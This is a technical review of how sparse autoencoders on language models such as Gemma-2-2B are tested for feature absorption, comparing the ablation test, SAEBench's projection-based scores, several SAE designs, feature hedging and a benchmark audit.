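The ablation test only works if researchers can write a prompt that reliably gets the model to answer correctly about a concept in a single token. This works well for first letters but is harder for many other concepts. For example, a model might represent that a passage is sarcastic without being able to answer a question about sarcasm, and there may be no single correct token.

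The rate also tends to be lower when the model is bad at the task. The test requires the probe to classify the token correctly but doesn't require the model to give the right answer. If the model doesn't use the letter information in an activation, removing the latent that carries it has little effect, so the token is unlikely to count as absorbed, but it still counts in the denominator. This may be why kubadvorak found that the rate rises with the model's accuracy. A low rate in a small model could therefore be due to poor spelling rather than a good SAE.

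### Absorption that the test misses

Chanin and colleagues describe their rate as a conservative baseline that probably underestimates the true amount of absorption. One reason is that the test requires a single dominant latent. Suppose two latents each supply half of the S direction on a token, and removing either lowers $m$ by 3. Neither effect exceeds the other by 1.0, so the token doesn't count as absorption, even though the main latent is inactive and the other two are clearly supplying the S direction in its place.

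Partial absorption also goes uncounted, because the main latents have to be completely silent. A variation on the four-feature toy model shows how much this can matter. Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the parent feature vary slightly while the child feature stayed at strength 1. The SAE then produced activations such as these:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
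|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

The child's latent writes a fixed mixture of the child and parent directions, so it can't adjust one without the other. It supplies about 0.78 of the parent direction whenever the child is present, and the parent's latent supplies the rest. The rest is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, but at a strength of 0.75 the child's latent already supplies enough, so the parent's latent turns off.

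The child's latent behaves almost the same way in all three rows where it fires, but only the last row meets the requirement that the main latent not fire. A small change in the strength of the parent feature determines whether the input can count as absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues consider the strict requirement valid for using the S latent as a detector, because even weak firing indicates that the word starts with S, and only complete silence causes a miss. But measuring how much of the S direction has moved to other latents also requires counting the cases where the main latent still fires weakly.

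## Testing for absorption by projecting onto the probe direction

SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes along a letter's probe direction, without ablating latents or checking the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues needed a test that works at every layer, and ablation fails at later ones. Ablation is also slow, and they wanted the benchmark to take no more than an hour or two per SAE.

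Another reason came from inspecting individual cases. Main latents often activated weakly instead of not at all, and several other latents together often supplied the missing part of the feature. In some SAEs, most cases of absorption followed one or both of these patterns, so the ablation test would have missed them.

In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues suggest similar changes to their own test. These would replace ablation with a minimum share of the probe direction that an absorbing latent must supply, let several latents reach that share together, and allow the main latents to fire weakly. Each change adds a threshold, and they found no principled way to choose how many latents to allow. They don't consider either version better in all cases. David Chanin later built the SAEBench test with Demian Till.

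### Partial absorption

In the toy model with a parent of varying strength, the parent's latent still fired weakly on some inputs that contained the child. This partial absorption gives a lower sparsity penalty than keeping the features separate. When both features have strength 1, the two latents' activations are 0.22 and 1.27, for a total penalty of 1.49. With two separate latents, the penalty would be about 2.

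Partial absorption can also arise when the hierarchy has exceptions. In another version of the toy model, the child appeared together with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, and every feature had a fixed strength of 1. When both were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.67, so the child's latent supplied about a third of the parent's direction. The ablation test would not count any of these inputs, because the parent's latent still fires on all of them.

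### How the projection test works

The projection of a vector onto the probe direction $p$ is its dot product with $p$, which measures how far the vector extends in that direction. The projection of the model's activation $a$ is the sum of contributions from the SAE's latents, its constant offset and its error:

$$a\cdot p = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i\cdot p) + b_{dec}\cdot p + e\cdot p$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its unit-length decoder direction, $b_{dec}$ is the decoder's offset, and $e$ is the SAE error term. Each latent's contribution, $f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$, is easy to compute because it requires only the stored activation, the SAE and the probe.

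The test adds up the contributions of two groups of latents:

$$M = \sum_{i\in S_{main}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p) \qquad\qquad A = \sum_{i\in S_{abs}} f_i\,(d_i\cdot p)$$

$S_{main}$ is the set of main latents for the letter, which k-sparse probing has already identified. $S_{abs}$ is the set of absorbing latents. A latent qualifies for $S_{abs}$ if it is outside $S_{main}$, makes a positive contribution, and has a cosine similarity of at least $\tau_{ps}$ with the probe direction. If more than $A_{max}$ latents qualify, the test keeps the $A_{max}$ with the largest contributions.

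A token shows absorption if it meets three conditions:

1. The probe classifies it correctly.
2. The main latents supply less than the activation's whole projection, so $M < a\cdot p$.
3. The absorbing latents supply at least a minimum share of that projection, so $A/(a\cdot p) \geq \tau_{pa}$.

Its score is then the absorbing latents' share of what the two groups supply together:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A+M}$$

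The test excludes tokens that the probe misclassifies. A remaining token scores 0 if it fails either of the other conditions, and the test averages the scores of all remaining tokens.

For example, suppose the probe correctly classifies three tokens, and each activation has a projection of 10. (These numbers are invented.)

| Token | Main latents supply | Absorbing latents supply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
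| A | 2 | 6 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5/9.5 = 0.05 |
| C | 10.5 | Any amount | 0 |

The average score is 0.27. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the score so that higher is better on all their charts. This SAE would appear at 0.73.

Token A is a clear case of partial absorption, but the ablation test would miss it because the main latents still fire. The two groups of latents supply 8 of the 10 units, so the other 2 must come from the offset or the error term. The score excludes those 2 units because it measures how the SAE divides the part of the direction that its latents represent. The absorbing latents' share of the model's whole projection would be 0.6.

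On token C, the main latents supply more than the whole projection, so something else must contribute a negative amount. This could be the offset, the error term, or latents that point away from the probe direction. The test counts such a token as free of absorption, which creates a sharp cutoff. If the absorbing latents supply 3 and the main latents supply 9.9, the score is 0.23, but if the main latents supply 10, the score is 0.

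The offset can also affect which tokens meet the second condition, because it adds the same amount to every projection. If that amount is positive, the main latents can capture everything that distinguishes S-words and still contribute less than the total projection. If it's negative, their contribution can exceed the total even when other latents also contribute substantially.

### What the published settings let through

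Karvonen and colleagues set the minimum share $\tau_{pa}$ to 0, the minimum similarity $\tau_{ps}$ to −1, and the maximum number of absorbing latents $A_{max}$ to the size of the dictionary, so none of these limits excludes anything. Any active latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if its decoder direction points even slightly towards the probe direction.

These settings avoid the arbitrary choices that troubled Chanin and colleagues and can detect absorption spread over many latents. But they also allow two kinds of false positives.

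One case is an ordinary miss, in which the main latents are inactive and no other latent replaces them. Suppose the token's activation has a projection of 10, and slight alignments in other latents add up to 0.3. The SAE's latents have lost almost all of the letter's direction, but the score is $0.3/(0.3+0) = 1$, the same as for a token on which another latent supplies the whole direction. With a minimum share of 0.4, this token would score 0, because the other latents supply only 3% of the projection.

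The formula therefore gives a score of 1 to almost every token on which the main latents are inactive, because at least one of the dozens of other active latents is almost certain to have a slightly positive projection onto the probe direction. An SAE's average score is thus at least roughly the share of tokens that its main latents miss. On those tokens, the score reflects the main latents' low recall but doesn't show whether absorption caused it.

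The other problem is that small accidental alignments add up. Suppose an SAE has 59 active latents, all firing equally strongly. The main latent has a similarity of 0.52 to the probe direction (the figure for the S latent, 6510), and the other 58 point in random directions. About 29 of those 58 will have a positive similarity, averaging about 0.0166 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. Together they contribute $29 \times 0.0166 \approx 0.48$ units for every 0.52 from the main latent, so a token that meets the second condition scores about 0.48.

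The other 29 latents have negative similarities that roughly cancel this contribution, but the formula leaves them out. They affect only the second condition, which about half the tokens would meet by chance if the offset and error contributed nothing. The average score would then be around one quarter, even though no latent had absorbed anything.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because real latents don't point in random directions or fire equally strongly. It also implies that scores should rise with L0, because more active latents produce more accidental alignments. Karvonen and colleagues find that scores fall as L0 rises, so accidental alignments can't explain the main trend in their results. They could still inflate individual scores, by amounts that may differ between SAEs.

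As with the ablation test, a main latent that fires too often can improve the score, because the score uses only tokens that start with the letter.

### Full absorption and the absorption score

SAEBench also reports a stricter number, the full absorption rate. It is the share of tokens on which the main latents are inactive and a single other latent supplies much of the projection onto the letter's probe direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports both numbers for SAEs trained on GPT-2 and gives the exact criteria. Every main latent must have an activation below $10^{-8}$, which is effectively zero. The latent with the largest contribution must supply at least 40% of the projection and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe direction.

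Full absorption counts similar cases to the ablation test, but it uses a latent's share of the projection instead of its effect on the model's answer. The thresholds date from the first version of SAEBench. On the benchmark's website, Karvonen and colleagues describe a December 2024 test that looked for tokens the main latents failed to classify and for one other latent that met the same thresholds of 0.025 and 0.4. The fractional score described above appears in their March 2025 version.

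The two numbers can differ greatly for the same SAE. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested four SAEs on a version of Gemma-2-2B with half the weights in its main components pruned: one that Google had trained on the original model, two copies of that SAE with 25% and 50% of their own weights removed, and a new one trained on the pruned model. The table gives their results for the residual stream at layer 12, averaged over letters.

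| SAE | Absorption score | Full absorption rate | Main latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.106 | 0.102 | 1.15 |
| Original, 25% pruned | 0.106 | 0.096 | 1.27 |
| Original, 50% pruned | 0.111 | 0.098 | 1.15 |
| Trained on the pruned model | 0.355 | 0.001 | 2.39 |

The new SAE's absorption score is more than three times as high as the original's, but its full absorption rate is about a hundred times lower. Its main latents are probably seldom all inactive at once, partly because it has about twice as many of them. The letter's direction may also be spread across so many other latents that none reaches 40%. A paper that reported only the full absorption rate would make the new SAE look almost free of absorption.

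The original SAE's figures are odd in a different way. A fully absorbed token has $M = 0$, so it also gets an absorption score of 1. These tokens contribute 0.102 of the average score of 0.106, and all the other tokens contribute only 0.004. With the published settings, small alignments should have added more. Either this run used stricter settings, or the main latents supplied the whole projection on nearly every token where they fired, which would give those tokens a score of 0.

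The absorption score is also much higher than the full absorption rate for the output of the layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately. There, the original SAE has an absorption score of 0.345 and a full absorption rate of 0.041, and the newly trained one has 0.409 and 0.001.

### Which number papers report

Karvonen and colleagues use the fractional score in their paper, but several later papers describe the stricter test under the same name. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, gives minimums of 0.025 for similarity and 0.4 for the share of the projection, and attributes them to the original SAEBench settings. These values match the December 2024 version of SAEBench but not the later SAEBench paper. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the score as a count of tokens. In its example, the main latent misses three of ten tokens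 and other latents cover all three, so the score is 30%. The fractional formula would give the same score only if the main latent had no shortfall on the other seven tokens.

*Feature Hedging* (2025), a study of how SAEs with too few latents mix correlated features, reports "absorption" in its main results and adds an "absorption fraction" in its extended results. The fraction also detects partial absorption, so "absorption" in the main results is probably the full absorption rate.

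Papers after SAEBench thus often describe the strict count under the name "absorption score", though a method description alone doesn't prove which of the software's numbers a paper used. The software seems to give consistent results. When Chanin reran the benchmark on a Gemma Scope SAE, the absorption result was within 0.012 of the published one.

The choice of absorption score matters most when papers compare SAEs with very different sparsity. *Time-Aware Feature Selection* (Li and Ren, 2025) reports a "mean absorption score" of 0.0068 for its new training method, compared with 0.0114 for a JumpReLU SAE and 0.1402 for a TopK SAE. The paper describes the strict test, with the 0.025 and 0.4 thresholds. Its SAE has an average of 3,280 active latents per token, more than the 2,304 dimensions of the activation it reconstructs, while the TopK SAE has 40. With thousands of latents active, the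 main latents are less likely to be inactive, and a single other latent is less likely to supply 40% of the projection. The low score is therefore weak evidence that the new method prevents absorption.

Readers also have to check whether higher or lower values are better. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the score, so higher is better, whereas lower is better for the scores Li and Ren report. Gupte and colleagues caption their absorption chart as if higher scores were better, but in their appendix they describe a higher value as more absorption.

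### Comparing the tests

All three measures start from the same labels, probes and main latents.

| | Ablation test | Full absorption in SAEBench | Absorption score in SAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must do | Represent the letter and name it in one token | Represent the letter | Represent the letter |
| State of the main latents | Silent | Silent | Supply less than the whole projection |
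| What other latents must do | One has a much larger effect on the answer than any other | One supplies at least 40% of the projection | Any number supply any positive amount |
| Result for each token | Yes or no | Yes or no | A share from 0 to 1 |
| What it misses | Partial and shared absorption | Partial absorption, and shared absorption if no latent reaches 40% | Absorption on tokens where the main latents supply the whole projection |
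| What it may count wrongly | Word latents with a chance alignment | Latents whose contribution the model doesn't use | Ordinary misses, accidental alignments, and contributions the model doesn't use |
| Usable layers in Gemma-2-2B | 0 to 17 | All 26 | All 26 |
| Cost | Gradient calculations for up to 200 missed tokens per letter | Part of the SAEBench run | 26 minutes per SAE, plus 33 minutes of setup |

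The times are for SAEs of width 16,000 on an Nvidia RTX 3090. SAEs on the same model and layer share the setup, so testing ten of them would take just under five hours. Absorption is still one of the slower parts of SAEBench, whose general sparse probing test takes 3 minutes per SAE. The projections are quick to compute, so most of the 26 minutes is probably spent fitting k-sparse probes for all the letters.

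Because the projection test doesn't use the model's answers, it is also less sensitive to how well the model spells. kubadvorak varied Gemma's accuracy on first letters by changing the number of solved examples in the prompt and corrupting some of them. As accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the rate from a single-latent version of the projection test stayed around 0.60. The projection test is therefore easier to use with a model that spells badly, but it can detect absorption where the ablation test detects none, as it did when kubadvorak tested whether words were capitalised.

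## Comparing autoencoders by their absorption scores

Papers proposing a new SAE design have mostly judged it by how well it reconstructs activations at a given L0. This measure can hide absorption because absorption lets an SAE reconstruct the same activation with fewer latents. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on absorption and seven other metrics. The SAEs have widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. They reconstruct residual stream activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

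| Design | How it limits the active latents |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalises the sum of the activations |
| P-annealing | Starts with that penalty and gradually moves towards counting active latents |
| Gated | Computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent |
| TopK | Keeps the K largest activations on each token |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, averaging K per token |
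| Matryoshka | Applies BatchTopK to nested dictionaries of increasing size |

Absorption and sparse probing make up the benchmark's "concept detection" group, which tests how closely individual latents match known concepts. The other metrics cover reconstruction, how well a language model can describe the latents, and how cleanly the SAE separates concepts. One of them, spurious correlation removal, tests whether removing a few latents can stop a profession classifier from relying on gender.

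Karvonen and colleagues call absorption and sparse probing diagnostic, whereas most of the other tasks resemble something people might use an SAE for. Finding a word's first letter doesn't require an SAE, but the absorption score is useful because it checks for a fault that could also affect latents people care about. Karvonen and colleagues also advise against merging the eight metrics into one number, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

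### What the benchmark found

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption and ReLU SAEs the most. The differences were large compared with those on noisier metrics such as sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs at 30 to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal, the metrics that separate the designs most clearly. The overall lead of Matryoshka SAEs on the benchmark is clearest at L0 values between 40 and 200, and above 200 they are often no better than other designs.

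The SAE designs rank differently by reconstruction than by absorption. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstruct activations best and Matryoshka SAEs rank fifth of the seven. Gated SAEs reconstruct better than p-annealing SAEs but consistently have more absorption. Someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone could easily pick one with unreliable letter latents.

Absorption falls as L0 rises, as it did in the ablation test. But a high L0 has drawbacks, including latents that are often harder for people to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across their metrics.

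Absorption gets worse with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. It also gets worse with width in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues tested at widths from 16,000 to a million on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained their own SAEs on the same number of tokens at every width, so the widest may have been further from fully trained. This could explain some of the trend, but probably not why it is weaker for Matryoshka SAEs, which were trained on the same number of tokens as the others.

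The pattern is different on Pythia-160M, probably because of that model's weaker spelling, so Karvonen and colleagues base their main comparisons on Gemma.

### How nested dictionaries reduce absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs whose smaller dictionaries sit inside larger ones. Their main SAEs have 65,536 latents and five nested dictionaries, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the five errors:

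$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss has another term that keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.)

Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 latents and the "short" latent is in the last group, which contributes only to the largest reconstruction. If the S latent stays off on "short", the other four reconstructions will lack the S direction and their errors will increase. With two perpendicular features of strength 1 and no other latent to represent them, each of those four errors would rise from 1 to 2. An ordinary SAE has only the largest reconstruction, where the "short" latent can supply the S direction without increasing the error. The nested loss doesn't protect against absorption in this way when the parent and child latents are in the same group, because every dictionary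 then includes both or neither.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with the SAEBench suite at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40 and the largest width, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The nested dictionaries therefore explained about two percentage points less variance, and training them was about 50% slower. When the researchers replaced the language model's activations with reconstructions, the model still predicted text about as well with either design, especially at higher L0 values.

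It isn't clear which of SAEBench's two measures the 0.05 and 0.49 are. Bussmann and colleagues define the rate as a share of tokens, as in the strict count, but they also describe main latents that only partly fire, as in the fractional score. If the figures are fractional scores, ordinary misses could account for part of the 0.49. The low Matryoshka figure would still be a good result, since it would mean that the main latents rarely fail to fire on words they should detect.

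The benchmark paper and the Matryoshka paper share authors and a set of baseline SAEs, so they don't independently confirm each other's results. In *Tree SAE*, a separate group (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also found much less absorption in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs, using GPT-2 small.

Bussmann and colleagues also found an example outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names had no such gaps.

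They then varied the design to find out which parts of it mattered, using shorter training runs of 200 million tokens.

| Change to the Matryoshka SAE | Absorption | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller dictionaries count for less in the loss | Worse | Model predicts text better from the reconstructions |
| Three nested dictionaries instead of five | Worse | Model predicts text better from the reconstructions |
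| Ten nested dictionaries instead of five | Slightly better | Much worse text prediction and harder-to-describe latents |
| Larger dictionaries can't influence how smaller ones train | Better at low L0 | Worse text prediction, sparse probing and spurious correlation removal |

In each case, the version with less absorption did worse on something else. Tuning a design only to reduce absorption could therefore make the SAE worse overall.

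### Feature hedging

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso identified another problem with small dictionaries. If an SAE has too few latents to give every feature its own, a latent for one feature also picks up part of another feature that tends to occur with the first. This reduces the average reconstruction error, but the latent no longer represents a single feature.

Consider an SAE with only one latent and two perpendicular features of strength 1. The parent appears in 25% of inputs, and the child appears in a fifth of those, so 20% of inputs contain only the parent and 5% contain both. Ideally, the latent would point exactly along the parent's direction. But suppose it tilts towards the child by an angle $\theta$. If the SAE uses the same unit vector for encoding and decoding and has no offsets, the average amount of squared length that it reconstructs is

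$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2$$

This is largest when $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.05/0.20 = 0.5$, which gives $\tan\theta \approx 0.24$. The best latent for reconstruction therefore contains about a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained such an SAE, they also found a ratio of about one quarter.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't fix this. The child never appears without the parent, so adding some of the child's direction doesn't make the latent fire more often. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to appear together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. When the SAE had a latent for each of two correlated but non-hierarchical features, it recovered both correctly.

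| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Do both features have latents? | Yes | No, one is missing |
| Required relationship | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| What changes | The parent's encoder and the child's decoder | The encoder and decoder of the same latent |
| Effect of a wider SAE | More absorption | Less hedging |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the extra latents, to separate the effect of the new latents from that of longer training. If an old latent was hedging, adding a latent for the missing feature should remove that feature from the old latent's decoder direction. They measured how much the old decoder directions changed along the new ones and subtracted the change expected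 along random directions. They used decoders because adding a child's latent to an SAE can cause absorption in the parent's encoder but should not change the parent's decoder.

Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, and it still hadn't reached zero at a width of 65,536. L0 had much less effect than width. In one test, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute that pages mainly use to link to style sheets.

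The smallest dictionary inside a Matryoshka SAE is effectively a narrow SAE, so its latents show hedging. Absorption gives the parent latent's encoder a negative component along the child's direction, which keeps the latent off when the child is present, while hedging gives it a positive component, which makes the latent fire more strongly. A Matryoshka SAE can therefore have less absorption partly because it has more hedging.

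Neither SAEBench score would detect this problem, because both use only words that start with the letter and measure contributions only along the letter's probe direction. If the S latent's decoder also contains some of the direction for "short" or another common S-word, the scores don't include that part. It could still matter to someone who used the latent to steer the model, because increasing the latent would also add some of that word's direction.

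Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two errors by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. They trained SAEs of width 32,768 on Gemma-2-2B, with five nested dictionaries and an average of 40 active latents, using ten random seeds for each weighting. In one version, each dictionary had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32 ($0.75^4$). This version did better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and a test of how well the SAE isolates individual concepts, and its absorption remained low.

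Spurious correlation removal instead improved with higher weights, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed in a toy model that one weight can't balance every pair of features. When a parent's children had very different frequencies, the best weight left slight hedging of the most common child and slight absorption of the rarest.

### Absorption in later designs

Cao and colleagues address absorption by building a hierarchy into the SAE. Their Tree SAE assigns parents to many of its latents, and a latent with a parent can fire only when that parent fires. If the S latent is the parent of the "short" latent, the S latent must fire whenever the "short" latent does. It could still fire too weakly, so this rule prevents full absorption between assigned pairs but not partial absorption.

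Cao and colleagues compared four designs at layer 5 of GPT-2 small, using 24,576 latents and target L0 values of 32, 48, 64 and 80. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similarly low absorption, well below that of TopK SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain the part of the activation that earlier choices left unexplained, had more absorption than TopK SAEs despite reconstructing activations best. The comparison between Tree and Matryoshka SAEs was careful because it matched the number of active latents within each level as well as the total.

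The comparison of Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs across widths is harder to interpret because L0 rose with width, from 8 to 64. Tree SAEs did better at a width of about 6,000, and the two designs did about equally well at 49,000. The designs can be compared at each width, but either the larger width or the higher L0 could explain why Tree SAEs lost their advantage.

Cao and colleagues also count a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4, which SAEBench's published method doesn't require. A latent with perfect precision would fail if it missed more than three quarters of the letter's words. If the test leaves out letters that have no qualifying latent, it could exclude some of the worst absorption. Their scores may therefore not be comparable with those in other papers, though the ranking within their own experiment is useful.

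*AbsTopK* instead lets activations be negative as well as positive, whereas other designs allow only zero or positive values. The same latent can therefore be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, AbsTopK had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and did better on every other task in the comparison.

However, negative activations complicate the absorption result. The paper's test requires a minimum similarity with the probe direction, so it would exclude a latent whose decoder points away from S, even though such a latent can supply the S direction when its activation is negative. The test could therefore miss some of the absorption in AbsTopK SAEs. It could also count absorption where there is none if it treats any main latent with a negative activation as inactive. A fair comparison would need a version of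 the test that handles both signs.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that depends on a whole batch of inputs to try to prevent absorption. Ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately, so using one latent instead of two always lowers the penalty. The new penalty squares each latent's activations, sums them across the batch and takes the square root. It then adds the results for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, weighting more similar pairs more heavily.

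A batch of five inputs shows the difference. All five contain the parent at strength 1, and the last also contains the child at strength 1. The table leaves out the weighting by similarity.

| Share of the parent absorbed on the last input | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Sum of activations | Batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6.00 | 3.24 |
| One third | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.05 | 5.72 | 3.16 |
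| All | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 5.41 | 3.41 |

The ordinary penalty, the sum of activations, is lowest with full absorption. The batch penalty is highest there, so it discourages full absorption. But it is lowest when one third of the parent is absorbed, rather than none. In general, the minimum is at an absorbed share of $1/(1+\sqrt{R})$, where $R$ is the parent's total squared activation on inputs without the child, divided by the child's total squared activation. In this example, $R$ is 4.

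Jin and colleagues examined 4,555 absorption pairs in SAEs with 65,536 latents and found a median $R$ of about 82, which puts the minimum at an absorbed share of about 0.1. In 88.1% of the pairs, the absorbed share was high enough for the penalty to reduce it. They report that the method reduces both absorption and splitting while preserving reconstruction. The penalty can leave some partial absorption, so the fractional score is a better test of the penalty than the strict count.

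Another difficulty is that the method compares each latent only with the latent whose decoder direction is most similar, which for a "short" latent might be a latent for a related word, not the S latent. The absorbing latent in the original case study had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe direction, so the penalty might be weak even if the method paired that latent with the S latent. A similar concern applies to OrtSAE, a 2025 design by Korznikov and colleagues that penalises similar decoder directions. Jin and colleagues make the related criticism that OrtSAE only indirectly affects when latents fire, which is where absorption shows up.

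### Making a fair comparison

These papers use different models, layers, widths and versions of the test, so their absorption scores don't form a single ranking. A new design needs its own baselines, trained on the same layer of the same model, at the same width and on the same data. Karvonen and colleagues note that they designed their metrics to compare SAEs on one model, not across models. Using published SAEs avoids having to train baselines, but a difference in absorption could then come from the training data or training length rather than the design.

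Changing L0 can alter absorption more than changing the design does, so L0 needs particular care. In kubadvorak's rerun, the absorption rate varied more than tenfold with L0 among SAEs of the same width. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the resulting curves. Their own targets were 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs that use a sparsity penalty can miss such targets, so the curves should use the L0 measured after training. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* follows this approach on GPT-2, with a matched range of sparsity levels for each design.

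Researchers should also train each SAE with several random seeds. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful features across runs or sparsity levels. Comparing one SAE of each design therefore can't show whether a small difference comes from the design or from chance. Repeating the evaluation on one trained SAE, as Chanin did in an audit of SAEBench, measures the noise in the test but not the variation between training runs.

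Finally, papers should report the score for each letter as well as the average. An average of 0.10 could come from an SAE whose 26 letter latents are all slightly unreliable, with every letter scoring about 0.10, or from one with 23 good latents whose letters score zero and three nearly useless ones whose letters score about 0.87. It would also help to report precision and the number of main latents for each letter.

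## Checking the scores against noise and planted hierarchies

A lower absorption score may not mean less absorption. The difference could come from random choices in the evaluation or from another property of the SAE, such as how often its letter latents fail to fire when they should. Researchers can see how much the score varies by chance if they repeat the evaluation. To detect the other problem, they need to test SAEs trained on known features or closely examine the latents that the tests flag.

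### An audit that leaves absorption out

Chanin published an audit of SAEBench in May 2026 but left out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than scoring an SAE's general quality. The audit therefore doesn't estimate the noise in absorption scores or include them in its comparison with published SAEBench results, which mostly agreed to within 0.012. Its three checks still show how the absorption score could be tested, and how badly a reasonable-looking metric can perform.

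For the first check, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, with a new random seed each time. The SAE didn't change, so any difference between runs was noise. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, and someone scores two SAEs once each, the scores have to differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores. The factor 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

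For the second check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features and tested whether the SAEs that recovered those features best also got the best scores. The table gives results from both checks for some of the metrics. Variation is the standard deviation as a share of the mean.

| Metric | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with recovery of known features |
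|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2% | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.5% | 0.016 | Needs real text |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 4.4% | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 6.2% | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 39% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Absorption | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing a few latents damages a classifier for one category, such as a profession, without damaging the classifiers for similar categories. On the synthetic data, scores from its standard version had no relation to how well an SAE had recovered the features. Spurious correlation removal did better with 10 latents, but it still ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

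For the third check, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored 28 checkpoints of each. With 500 latents removed, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants by more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best with each seed.

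These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs. Their clearest advantages in SAEBench were on absorption and spurious correlation removal, and the audit advises against using the spurious correlation metric. The case therefore depends more on absorption, which the audit didn't test. A difference as large as 0.05 against 0.49 is unlikely to be noise, but the audit doesn't show whether a difference of 0.02 is meaningful.

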